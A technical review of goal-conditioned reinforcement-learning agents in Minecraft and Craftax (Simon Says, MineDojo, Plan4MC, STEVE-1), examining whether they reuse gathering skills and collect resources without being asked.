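The fixed bonus gives the same reward for a sapling as for a diamond, and saplings are common. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that this could distract the agent from hard requests, because it could earn more reward by collecting easy items it already knew how to get.

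The first copy of any item earns a reward of $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. If the agent fulfils a hard request one time in twenty, an attempt earns 0.05 on average, the same as collecting any two easy items it doesn't yet have in this episode. Collecting one of each of the 24 surface items earns 0.6, so an agent with five minutes may reasonably spend them on the surface.

The current goal does not require this gathering, but the researchers rewarded it, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would do without the bonus. The evidence that it happened is also indirect, consisting of the reward structure and the improvement when easy items stopped earning the bonus. The researchers do not report how many unnecessary logs the agent picked up.

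That change was the dynamic bonus. The researchers kept a running average of the agent's success with each requested item, and an item earned a bonus only while its average was below 10 per cent. With easy items no longer earning a bonus, they could also raise the multiplier from 0.05 to 0.5 without distracting the agent more. The agent learned about 70 items, up from 43. Because the multiplier changed as well as the list of bonus items, one can't credit the whole gain to removing the distraction.

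The dynamic bonus also changes the value of wood to the agent. Once logs are off the bonus list, they are useful only when someone requests them or when they lead to something else that earns a reward. Kanitscheider and colleagues note that an agent without the prerequisites for any item still on the list has an incentive to get those prerequisites first. So it might fetch wood during a request for a sapling because it needs the wood for a stone axe, which still carries a bonus. Someone who knew only the request would think the agent was hoarding.

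The researchers could easily have told these apart. The agent's input includes the list of items that currently carry a bonus, so they could have emptied that list, asked for saplings and counted the logs, but they do not report such a test.

### Learning to do it before learning when

According to Kanitscheider and colleagues, the agent learns each item in two phases under the dynamic bonus. For example, it first learns to mine coal whatever the request, because coal always earns the bonus. It therefore also mines coal when coal is requested, so its measured success with that request rises. When success passes 10 per cent, the bonus for coal disappears. After that, the agent is rewarded for coal only when coal is requested or useful for something else, and it gradually associates mining coal with the code.

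The mutual information between action and goal should be near 0 while the agent mines coal for every request, and should rise as the agent becomes selective. If this account is right, the agent shared gathering across goals from the start and had to learn when not to gather.

But the researchers propose the two phases to explain how the rewards interact. Their published curves show the agent's success with each item only when that item was requested, so they don't show how often it collected coal when asked for something else.

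### Choosing what to ask for

In the last refinement, the researchers changed how often they requested each item. Random requests waste practice on items that the agent has already mastered and on items that are still out of reach. They therefore favoured items for which the success rate was changing, a quantity they call learning progress. For each item they kept a fast-moving average of the success rate, $p_{\text{fast}}$, and a slower one, $p_{\text{slow}}$, and computed

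$$LP = \left| f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}}) \right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1 - 2p)}.$$

The function $f$ magnifies differences between low success rates because the aim was to learn many items rather than perfect a few. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts as 0.19, and a rise from 60 to 70 per cent counts as 0.02. About 90 per cent of requests were for the roughly 20 per cent of items with the most progress.

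Kanitscheider and colleagues objected to the simpler rule of practising whatever the agent gets right about half the time, because a middling success rate may have nothing to do with learning. Jungle planks, for instance, are available only to an agent that starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20 per cent of episodes, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, and under the simpler rule it might keep practising that task forever.

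The learning-progress curriculum brought the total to 82 items. Part of the gain probably comes from prerequisites. If the agent is often asked for iron ingots, it has iron in its inventory more often, so it has more chances to discover what it can make from iron.

### Forgetting the underground

Because the formula uses an absolute value, an item also gets more practice when the agent is getting worse at it. When the researchers counted only improvements, the agent still reached 79 items at its best, but its total repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered.

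The researchers traced the cycles to a feedback loop. If the agent gets a little better at finding saplings, it receives more requests for them and spends more time on the surface. There it also gets better at collecting other surface items, which leads to still more surface requests. Meanwhile, it forgets how to get underground items when asked. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, its success underground starts to rise again, and the curriculum returns to those items. The researchers took the quick recovery as a sign that much of the ability had remained in the network.

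The items that rose and fell together shared a location. This suggests that the skill the agent shared among its goals was partly being in the right place, which is broader than a skill for one material. The pattern is still compatible with a shared skill for wood, because most surface items are wooden and the agent kept practising with wood while it forgot about mining. A stone pickaxe requires wood and then a trip underground, and the agent probably lost the second part. That would explain the quick recovery, because the agent would have kept half of the routine. Nobody has checked this by looking at what the agent did when asked for an underground item during one of the low points.

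Other multi-goal agents forget in a similar way. The low-level policy in *HERAKLES* (2025) learns new goals as they appear during training. The agent scored 15 after 250,000 steps when up to a fifth of the data in each update came from other goals, and 10 without this mixing.

### How much weight the results can bear

Kanitscheider and colleagues trained each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although they say that results varied little between runs. They released the study as "partial work", without the comparisons with other methods they would have wanted in a finished paper. The increases from 17 to 43 to 70 items are large enough that they would probably appear again in repeated runs. The difference between 79 and 82 might not, but the cycles of forgetting are a better reason to prefer the second curriculum.

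The study suggests that the network reused gathering skills across items. It learned dozens of items that depend on wood, and it is unlikely to have learned to approach a tree separately for each. But the study did not compare it with separate networks for separate items, as the policy sketches study did, or hold back an item to test whether the agent could learn it faster with its existing skills.

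### Later experiments with many goals

Later work in Minecraft has tended to give the agent more help. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning on many tasks after large-scale pretraining. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) uses 20 training tasks, beginning with mining logs, and a sequence of steps that starts with ten logs and 20 planks. The closest follow-ups to "Simon Says" are in Crafter and Craftax, where researchers can feasibly repeat their runs.

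Other experiments largely confirm how hard it is to learn from the requested goal alone. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* describes an agent for Craftax with 256 goals in text form. When the agent trained only on placing a furnace, or only on having 64 wood, it had no success with that goal after about 1.5 billion steps. When it could also practise other goals that a language model had judged in advance to be helpful, its success rate reached 79 per cent for the furnace and 17 per cent for the wood. In the best run for wood, the agent first practised collecting smaller amounts. An agent rewarded only for a distant goal may therefore never start gathering, even when the goal requires it. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) reported the same kind of failure in Minecraft mazes, where an agent trained only on the hardest maze made no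 progress.

The size of the problem depends on the goals, however. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 136 goals in Craftax-Classic and 512 in the full game, with five runs of each. A standard agent that learned only from the goal it was pursuing did fairly well on the smaller set and poorly on the larger one.

Their remedy takes the place of the collection bonus. A network they call LEO estimates, for every goal $g$ at once, how much each action is worth. After an action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, training moves the estimate $Q_g(s,a)$ toward

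$$R_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s', a'),$$

where $R_g(s')$ is the reward that reaching $s'$ would have earned if $g$ had been the goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent comes across coal while looking for a sapling. Kanitscheider and colleagues would have paid it for the coal. LEO pays nothing, but it records that these moves would have been good ones if the goal had been coal. The agent gets the benefit of the accident without acquiring a reason to mine coal during a request for saplings.

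LEO did well on hard goals but was often worse than ordinary agents on easy ones, probably because the network has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. Matthews and colleagues therefore combined it with a second network that receives the current goal as input. The combined agent first learned to get coal clumsily through LEO. Those early successes gave the second network examples to learn from, and it became good at the task. Without LEO, it never learned to get coal. These two phases are similar to those in "Simon Says", and here the researchers plotted them. But LEO learns about coal from accidents, so the agent doesn't have to go through a period of mining coal under every goal.

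Other researchers also make use of failed attempts. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model look at what an agent did in Craftax-Classic and suggest instructions that would fit it. This is a form of hindsight relabelling, which treats something the agent achieved as the goal it had been given. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model designs practice tasks for Craftax, but the agent still earns rewards for all achievements, not only for the one it is supposed to practise.

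Results for the learning-progress curriculum have been more mixed. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used it in Crafter without a collection bonus. They mixed 15 basic tasks with 90 repeats, such as "collect 5 wood", and more than a thousand impossible tasks. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. Over ten runs, the median agent learned 4 tasks with uniform sampling and 55 with the curriculum, but under the curriculum it spent a lot of its practice on the repeats. When a language model filtered out tasks that people would find boring, the agent learned 82.

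Those 82 tasks include some of the best evidence for reuse in a flat network. Only 14 were basic tasks. The other 68 were repeats, which the filter was meant to exclude from practice. An agent that had learned to collect one piece of wood could apparently collect several on request with little further training. It had an advantage over the agent in "Simon Says" because its input encoded the words of the request, and "collect 5 wood" shares most of its words with "collect 3 wood".

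Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, reproduced the learning-progress result in Crafter, but a simpler rule did significantly better there. It picks tasks in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and so favours tasks that the agent gets right about half the time. Kanitscheider and colleagues had argued against this kind of rule. With the 256 goals in Craftax, however, learning progress beat a rule based on middling difficulty. The best choice probably depends on how many tasks have a stuck success rate, as with jungle planks. None of these methods helped Sullivan and colleagues much in two more complicated games, NetHack and Neural MMO, although there the curriculum chose maps or starting conditions instead of goals. They suspect that crafting worlds suit such methods unusually well, because success with one item puts the next within reach.

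Unneeded gathering has received much less attention than success rates. An exception is *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, by Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026). They worried that agents in Craftax would learn generic routines that serve many goals and run them regardless of the instruction, so they counted an attempt as a success only if the agent followed the instruction and triggered no extraneous achievements. On single-goal instructions, agents that received only the instruction succeeded 10 to 19 per cent of the time, and agents that received a plan from a language model succeeded 34 to 44 per cent of the time.

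Under this scoring, an agent could fail just for collecting wood on its way to an unrelated goal. But it would also fail if it never reached the goal, and might fail if it reached the goal but didn't signal that it was done. The low scores therefore don't show how often the agents gathered too much. Counting the extra achievements separately for each instruction would show this.

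## MineDojo and Plan4MC: text-conditioned tasks and a graph of separate skills

MineDojo is a collection of several thousand Minecraft tasks, each with a goal written in English. Plan4MC is an agent that plays in the same simulator and can make dozens of items. The agents that came with MineDojo started with every tool they needed, so they reveal little about shared gathering. Plan4MC uses a single network to collect logs for all its wooden items, but an ordinary search program calculates when the agent needs logs and how many.

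### Three thousand tasks

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022, *MINEDOJO*) wanted an environment where one agent could attempt a very wide range of goals. The *Benchmarking Suite* section of MineDojo's online guide lists 3,142 tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 895 | Get wool from a sheep |
| Tech tree | 213 | Make and use a wooden sword, starting with nothing |
| Combat | 471 | Fight a bat in a forest |
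| Survival | 2 | Stay alive as long as possible |
| Creative | 1,560 | Build a haunted house with a zombie inside |
| Playthrough | 1 | Defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss |

A program can check success from the game state for every task except the creative ones. The tasks are less varied than their total suggests, since most of the harvest and combat tasks just combine a target, a starting inventory and a type of terrain. *MCU* (2023), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that many of the tasks are repetitive and that researchers can run only those with a clear reward signal.

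The repetition is useful for studying gathering, though. "Harvest wool" comes in four versions, with or without shears in the inventory and with or without a sheep nearby. In the easiest version, the agent only has to walk up to the sheep and shear it. In the hardest, it first has to make shears from iron, and getting iron takes wood and stone. So the same goal can require a long chain of gathering or none. The goal text in the easiest version also mentions the shears and the sheep, so a careful experimenter would want to use the same wording in every version.

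Users can also write their own versions by setting the starting inventory, the terrain and the animals nearby, as MineDojo's *Task Customization* explains. With a few lines of code, someone could test for goal-independent gathering by giving an agent shears and 64 planks and asking it for wool.

### A reward learned from video

Writing helpful intermediate rewards for thousands of tasks would take too long, so Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP, a model that estimates how well a short Minecraft video matches a sentence. They trained it on 640,000 clips from narrated YouTube videos, each paired with the words spoken during the clip. Training raises the model's score for a clip paired with its own narration and lowers the score for a clip paired with another clip's narration.

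To turn this into a reward, they gave MineCLIP the last 16 frames of what the agent had seen, the goal, and some sentences that describe other tasks. If there are $N$ sentences in all and MineCLIP gives the goal a probability of $P$, the reward for that step is

$$r = \max\left(P - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right).$$

Suppose the goal is "shear a sheep" and the other sentences are "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". A random guess would give each sentence a probability of 0.25. If MineCLIP gives the goal a probability of 0.65, the agent's reward for that step is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40. If MineCLIP gives it 0.20, the reward is zero. In tasks with a programmed success check, the agent also gets a reward for succeeding.

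This formula suited moving animals but not stationary objects. An agent told to find a portal could learn to stare at one from a distance, since the image already matched the sentence. For these tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in $P$ from one step to the next.

With such a short window, MineCLIP can reward only behavior that currently looks like the goal. If an agent needs shears and starts by chopping a tree, the video looks nothing like shearing, so the agent would probably receive no reward for the wood. That might suit a designer who wants to test unprompted gathering, but the agent would have to discover the whole chain from tree to shears by chance.

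### Twelve tasks with the tools supplied

Fan and colleagues trained agents on 12 tasks, divided into three groups of four. They used one network per group and gave it the goal as an encoded sentence. They later trained a single network on all 12 tasks by having it imitate successful attempts from the earlier training. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each.

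| Task | Supplied at the start | One agent per group | One agent for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animals* | | | |
| Milk a cow | Empty bucket | 64.5 | 91.5 |
| Hunt a cow | Diamond sword | 83.5 | 46.8 |
| Shear a sheep | Shears | 12.1 | 73.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | Diamond sword | 8.1 | 27.0 |
| *Monsters* | | | |
| Fight a spider | Diamond sword, shield, diamond armour | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Fight a zombie | Same | 47.3 | 27.1 |
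| Fight a zombie pigman | Same | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Fight an enderman | Same | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Creative* | | | |
| Find a Nether portal | – | 37.4 | 99.1 |
| Find an ocean | – | 33.4 | 95.1 |
| Dig a hole | Iron shovel | 91.6 | 85.8 |
| Lay carpet | Carpets | 97.6 | 96.5 |

None of these tasks requires gathering as a step toward something else. Milk and wool are raw materials, but here they are the final goals. The agents' 89 actions covered movement, the camera, "use" and "attack". Fan and colleagues left out crafting and inventory management because no task required them. So we can't learn from these agents whether a network shares one way of getting wood among several goals, or whether it would fetch wood without being told to.

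The four tasks could share something simpler, such as walking up to an animal, but the goal had to determine which animal the agent approached and what it did there. Cows, sheep and pigs all stood near the agent at the start, and acting on the wrong one counted as a failure.

It is unclear from the scores whether it worked that way. The single agent did better than the group agents on six tasks and worse on four, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Scores on individual tasks also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points for milking a cow.

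Better evidence comes from two tasks that the 12-task agent had never practised, hunting a pig and getting string from a spider. Its success rates were initially 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, and rose to 46.0 and 36.5 per cent after further training with the MineCLIP reward. New agents with the same amount of training on these tasks reached 0 and 12.5 per cent. "Simon Says" includes no such comparison.

Fan and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned transferable knowledge about hunting and collecting resources. The new agents had the same pretrained vision and the same reward, so the earlier practice must account for the difference. But some of the transferred skills may have been more basic, such as walking in a straight line or attacking several times in a row. An agent that had practised only the four creative tasks would have been a useful third comparison. If it had learned to hunt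 pigs just as fast, general competence would explain the faster learning.

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, criticized the agent for failing to generalize beyond its original tasks without more reinforcement learning. The scores of 1.3 and 1.6 per cent support this criticism. STEVE-1's own agent takes MineCLIP encodings as goals. Changing the scenery reduced success less than changing the goal. In unfamiliar terrain, weather and light, the success rate for milking a cow stayed at about 65 per cent, while hunting a cow fell from 84 to 56 per cent and fighting a spider from 81 to 62 per cent.

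*RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for MineDojo's method on ten tasks, some of which require gathering materials. A version with automatic crafting got milk 46 per cent of the time and wool 50 per cent, but scored 3 per cent for a crafting table and 0 for sticks, a wooden pickaxe and a bed. Since crafting was automatic, the agents were most likely failing to collect the wood.

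### Finding, manipulating and crafting

*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan et al., 2023) presents Plan4MC, an agent that uses many small skills of three kinds instead of learning each long task as a whole. A search program puts the skills in order.

Crafting skills take a single action and need no training. If the ingredients are in the inventory, they always work.

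Manipulation skills act on something close by. The agent has separate networks for taking a log, mining stone, milking a cow, shearing a sheep, placing a crafting table and so on. Yuan and colleagues trained each one with reinforcement learning in a setting that suited it, and they rewarded some of them with MineCLIP. For logs and stone they used the distance $d_t$ between the agent and the target at step $t$, as measured by the simulator:

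$$r_t = \begin{cases} d_{t-1} - d_t & \text{if the target is in view, at least 1.5 blocks away,} \\ 2 & \text{if it is closer than 1.5 blocks,} \\ -2 & \text{if it is out of view.} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives a small reward for approaching the tree and a larger one for staying next to it, which it must do because getting a log takes many blows. It also receives a reward for getting the log. The network trained in a forest, where trees are always nearby, and succeeded in 56 per cent of its attempts.

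On open plains, the same network would hardly ever reach a tree by accident. Trees there are usually more than 20 blocks away, and Yuan and colleagues found that an agent moving at random gets only about 5 blocks from its starting point in 500 steps.

The finding skill solves this problem by exploring until the target is near. Its upper level divides an area of 110 by 110 blocks into 121 squares, chooses where to go, and earns a reward of 1 each time the agent enters a new square. The lower level, trained to walk to points 10 blocks away, takes the agent there. In 1,000 steps on plains, the skill took the agent about 26 blocks from the start, compared with 18 for a simple hand-written walking program and 7 for random movement.

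Neither level's reward depends on trees, cows or stone. The agent explores the same way whatever it is looking for, and the target determines only when it stops. In Sutton and colleagues' terms, "find a tree" and "find a cow" are two options with the same policy $\pi$ and different termination conditions $\beta$. InfoBot's measure is 0 bits during the search, as it was inside the "get wood" module.

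Finding is therefore the most widely shared part of Plan4MC. The log network is used for every goal that needs wood, but the finding network is also used for goals that need wool, beef or stone, because the agent has to reach these before it can collect them. As with the "get wood" module, not giving the finding network the goal probably makes the agent walk farther than it needs to, since a person looking for wood heads for the edge of a forest and a person looking for cows heads for open grass.

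### A graph of what needs what

Yuan and colleagues drew up a graph in advance to connect the skills. Each entry lists what the skill consumes, what it requires but leaves intact, and what it produces. For example, mining cobblestone consumes one nearby piece and requires a wooden pickaxe. Making a bed consumes three planks and three pieces of wool and requires a crafting table nearby.

They had the language model ChatGPT write these entries from a few examples, then checked them against a Minecraft database and corrected mistakes in 6 of 55 skills. The graph was complete before the agent took its first step, whereas in CODE-SHARP it grows during training.

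The search starts from the goal and works backward through the graph. For each item the goal requires, it subtracts what the agent already has. If there is a shortfall, it adds the skill that produces the missing item, then checks what that skill requires. The chain ends at the finding skills, which have no requirements. The search keeps a tally of any surplus a step produces, so later steps can use it.

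After any skill other than crafting, the search removes everything "nearby" from the tally, on the assumption that the agent has moved. A crafting table that the agent placed before going to mine is then no longer available.

This affects how much wood the agent plans to collect for a stone pickaxe. In Minecraft, one log makes 4 planks, 2 planks make 4 sticks, and a crafting table takes 4 planks. A wooden pickaxe takes 3 planks and 2 sticks, and a stone pickaxe takes 3 pieces of cobblestone and 2 sticks. Starting with nothing, a plan under these rules looks like this:

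| Stage | Steps | Materials left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tree, take a log, make planks (three times) | 9 | 12 planks |
| Make sticks | 1 | 10 planks, 4 sticks |
| Make a crafting table and place it | 2 | 6 planks, 4 sticks |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 1 | 3 planks, 2 sticks |
| Find stone and mine it (three times) | 6 | 3 planks, 2 sticks, 3 cobblestone |
| Find a tree, take a log, make planks | 3 | 7 planks, 2 sticks, 3 cobblestone |
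| Make a second crafting table and place it | 2 | 3 planks, 2 sticks, 3 cobblestone |
| Make the stone pickaxe | 1 | 3 planks |

The plan has 25 steps and takes four logs. The first three are enough for the wooden pickaxe, and the fourth is for a second crafting table, which needs one more plank than the agent has left. A human player would more likely break the first table and carry it along, and need only three logs. *BAR* (2025), which describes a later planning agent, also gives three logs for the wooden pickaxe, in an example where the agent runs out of planks and corrects its plan.

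The step counts that Yuan and colleagues give for wooden items fit this arithmetic. They list 12 planned steps for a chest. A chest takes 8 planks and its crafting table takes 4, so the plan needs three logs. Finding three trees, taking the logs and turning them into planks takes 9 steps, and the other 3 are making the table, placing it and making the chest. The longest plan they describe, for an iron pickaxe, has 117 steps but uses only 16 different skills.

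Plan4MC runs the first skill in such a plan for a while, checks its inventory and surroundings, and then runs the search again. If the stone turns out to be next to the crafting table, the new plan leaves out the second table and the fourth log. In one attempt to make a bed, the agent failed to get wool from a sheep, so the next search sent it to find a sheep again.

Replanning makes up for many of the failures of individual skills. A wooden pickaxe takes three logs, and an agent with one try at each and a 56 per cent chance of success would get all three only 18 per cent of the time. With replanning, Plan4MC made the pickaxe in 53 per cent of its attempts.

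### Results and what came after

Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on 40 tasks in four groups of ten. Some tasks started with tools in the inventory. To measure what the finding skill contributed, they also ran a version that skipped the finding steps in its plans. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Group | Plan4MC | Without finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden items | 42 | 19 |
| Stone items | 29 | 10 |
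| Items from ores | 27 | 24 |
| Items from animals | 32 | 17 |

Skipping the finding steps cut the success rate by more than half for wood and stone, and by nearly half for animals. It made little difference for ores, probably because the agent reaches them with a separate skill for digging down. The agent therefore depends on the finding skill across many goals. Yuan and colleagues did not try training a separate finding network for each target, so the comparison doesn't establish whether sharing one network works better.

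These scores were good in 2023 but are far below what agents achieve now. Liu and colleagues soon beat Plan4MC on all ten tasks they compared, scoring 64 per cent on the stone pickaxe against Plan4MC's 17. Their system uses the language model GPT-4 to choose which parts of a task to write as code and which to leave to reinforcement learning. They objected that Plan4MC needs people to define every skill and build a training environment for each one.

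Since then, making wooden and stone tools has become routine. Starting with nothing, the agent in *Optimus-1* (2024) made a wooden pickaxe in all of its 30 attempts and a stone pickaxe in 97 per cent. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports success rates of about 98 per cent for wooden items, 93 for stone, 52 for iron and 15 for diamond. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Plan4MC's because the test conditions differ, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

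### Who notices that wood is missing

Plan4MC passes the reuse test completely, and no experiment is needed to show it, because the same network runs whenever a plan contains "take a log", whether the goal is a chest, a bed or an iron pickaxe. As with policy sketches, the designers decided in advance which skills would be shared. But they wrote one graph instead of a sketch for every task, and the search can use it to produce a list of steps for any item in the graph.

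The unprompted gathering test is harder to apply because the answer depends on what counts as the agent. If a user asks Plan4MC for a chest without mentioning wood, it will look for a tree, so the system as a whole gathers without being told to. It does this by searching backward through a recipe that ChatGPT wrote and people corrected. The network that collects the logs was trained with rewards for approaching trees and getting wood. Its training included no chests, so it has not learned what the logs are for.

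An agent like this can also gather correctly for goals it has never attempted. If someone adds a new wooden item to the graph, the search will immediately calculate the right number of logs from the item's entry, whereas a flat agent would have to generalize to get the number right. The calculation depends on the entry being correct. For example, if one of ChatGPT's six mistakes had been to list planks as an ingredient of milk, and it had not been corrected, Plan4MC would have gathered wood every time before milking a cow.

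As long as the graph is right, there is little room for goal-independent gathering. The search subtracts what the agent already has, so an agent that starts with enough planks won't visit a tree, and a goal that needs no wood never calls the log network. Any surplus comes from the recipes, like the three planks left over from the stone pickaxe. The plan for that pickaxe actually gathers too little wood at first. The agent leaves the trees with three logs, mines stone, and then has to find another tree because it is one plank short. Even a slight tendency to take more wood than the next step required would have avoided the second trip.

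## STEVE-1: gathering on request, and what happens when only the final goal is given

STEVE-1 is a single network that receives a goal, either as a sentence or as a short video clip, and plays Minecraft with mouse and keyboard. Unlike Plan4MC, it has no search program to work out when the agent needs wood. It goes to a tree when asked for wood, but almost never when asked for planks while it has no wood, although it can make planks from logs it already has.

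Both results have a lot to do with how STEVE-1 was trained. It is adapted from VPT, a model that Baker and colleagues trained to imitate Minecraft players.

### Why VPT chops trees without a goal

Online videos of Minecraft show what was on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while a program recorded their inputs. About 2,000 hours of these recordings were enough to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. It got 91 per cent of key presses right. The researchers used it to label the actions in the online videos, then trained VPT on those videos to predict each player's next action from the earlier frames alone.

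The choice of training videos explains much of VPT's tree-chopping. The researchers searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", found about 270,000 hours of video, and kept the 70,000 or so that showed survival mode without distracting overlays. Players in survival mode start with nothing and have to gather or craft every item, so these recordings are likely to contain a lot of tree-chopping. VPT would probably chop much less if it had been trained on footage from creative mode, where players have unlimited blocks without gathering them.

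How much wood the model collects also depends on the recordings it is trained on. Further training on videos of people's first minutes in a new world made it collect 4.3 times as many logs as before. After further training on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and collected 7 times as many logs, because people building houses collect more wood.

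### Rewards on the way to a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train VPT to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. The best version, which had first imitated the early-game videos, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. For human players with the same goal, the figures were 57, 15 and 12 per cent. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably, though it occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves.

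The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, including logs, so this doesn't test unprompted gathering, but it does bear on surplus gathering. Five logs are enough to make everything on the list. The researchers rewarded up to eight because they thought a sensible player would want spare wood for fuel or another crafting table. The agent rarely collected the extra three. Each was worth an eighth of a point, while an iron pickaxe was worth 4, so with only ten minutes, the agent could probably earn more by spending its time on other items. VPT hadn't picked up a strong tendency to stock up on wood from its players.

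Imitation still mattered during reinforcement learning, when an extra penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to VPT's. Without the penalty, the agent learned to get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables and then stopped improving, probably because it forgot the later skills while it practised the early ones.

### Asking VPT for wood and for a house

VPT can't follow text instructions. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a version that also received the videos' captions, so that they could later prompt it with sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood". The agent collected significantly more oak logs with that sentence than with the others they tried.

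The prompt "I'm going to make a house" was less successful. A house needs wood, but the agent collected fewer logs than when the prompt mentioned wood, and researchers watching the videos couldn't tell whether it was working toward a house any more than usual. The agent also tended to ignore requests that went against its usual behavior. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the prompt asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one, as most players would.

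The earlier agent didn't follow instructions closely enough, and giving it a distant goal did little to change what it gathered. STEVE-1 largely solves the first problem.

### Goals from the next ten seconds

Lifshitz and colleagues express every goal as something the agent might see. They use MineCLIP, the MineDojo model that scores how well a video matches a sentence. It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that videos and sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A goal for STEVE-1 is the embedding of a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play. The network multiplies this embedding by a learned matrix and adds the result to its representation of each new frame.

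The training recordings had no goals, so the researchers added them by hindsight relabelling, which uses what the player did a little later as the goal. Suppose a player walks to a tree, gets a log at step 150, opens the inventory and makes planks at step 260. The procedure picks a random moment between 15 and 200 steps ahead. If it picks step 150, the goal for every step up to that point is the embedding of the clip where the player gets the log. It then picks another moment, say step 260, and the goal for steps 151 to 260 is the embedding of the clip where the player makes planks. The network learns to predict the player's actions from the frames and the goal.

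The researchers call this packed hindsight relabelling because one training sequence contains several goals in turn, which also trains the network to switch between them. The recordings totalled about a month of continuous play. Most came from contractors building houses or trying to get a diamond pickaxe, and the rest came from versions of VPT playing on their own.

To accept a typed request, STEVE-1 needs a second, much smaller model that turns the embedding of a sentence into the embedding of a matching video. Lifshitz and colleagues trained this model on 2,000 clips they had labelled by hand and about 50,000 that MineCLIP had matched to sentences automatically. Training STEVE-1 cost about $60 in computing, because VPT had already learned most of what STEVE-1 needed.

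STEVE-1 follows its goals quite literally. When the researchers used goal clips that showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. They fixed this by moving the automatically chosen clips a few frames later.

### Turning up the goal

Even with this training, the agent often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done. Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed a remedy from image generators, called classifier-free guidance. In a random 10 per cent of cases during training, they removed the goal, so the same network also learned how players act in general. When the agent plays, it calculates two sets of scores for the available actions, one with the goal $g$ and one without, and combines them:

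$$\ell_{\text{guided}}(a) = (1+\lambda)\,\ell(a \mid s, g) - \lambda\,\ell(a \mid s).$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's score for action $a$ given what it has seen, $s$. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the goal counts.

Take an agent that could either hit a tree or dig in the ground, and suppose the request is for dirt. Without the goal, the scores are 2 for the tree and 0 for digging, which gives digging a probability of 12 per cent. With the goal, they are 1.5 and 0.5, and digging rises to 27 per cent. The goal has pushed the agent in the right direction, but it would still usually hit the tree. With $\lambda = 6$, the value that the researchers used for typed requests, the scores become

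$$\text{tree: } 7 \times 1.5 - 6 \times 2 = -1.5, \qquad \text{dig: } 7 \times 0.5 - 6 \times 0 = 3.5,$$

and the probability of digging is over 99 per cent.

There is a close connection with InfoBot's measure. In terms of probabilities, and leaving out a constant, the formula is the same as

$$\log \pi_{\text{guided}}(a) = \log \pi(a \mid s,g) + \lambda \big[ \log \pi(a \mid s,g) - \log \pi_0(a \mid s) \big],$$

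where $\pi_0$ is the behaviour without a goal. The bracket compares the agent's behaviour under the goal with its default, and InfoBot's measure is the average of that comparison. InfoBot loses reward for departing from its default, whereas guidance exaggerates every departure.

Guidance changes nothing when a goal leaves the agent as likely to chop as it is by default, but if the goal makes chopping even slightly less likely, guidance reduces it much further.

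### One skill from VPT

When asked for each material in a typed request, STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood and 75 times as much dirt as a version of VPT with no goal. The wood figure is probably lower partly because VPT already chops some trees by default. STEVE-1 also collected 4.4 times as much wood as the version of VPT that received captions, in half the time.

Guidance accounts for much of this. With the best setting of $\lambda$, the agent collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as with $\lambda = 0$. Guidance makes a large difference even though the agent already tends to chop trees, because each test lasted only two and a half minutes and VPT spends much of its time running around. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that a version of VPT trained on early-game videos found a log in 84 per cent of hour-long games, and took 6.3 minutes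 on average when it did.

To see where the skill came from, Lifshitz and colleagues gave the same training to four networks, one with random weights and three that started from different versions of VPT. The network with random weights learned to get dirt fairly well but, unlike the other three, could not find and chop down trees. The new training took only about 1 per cent as much computing as VPT's, so it seems to have linked requests to a skill that VPT already had.

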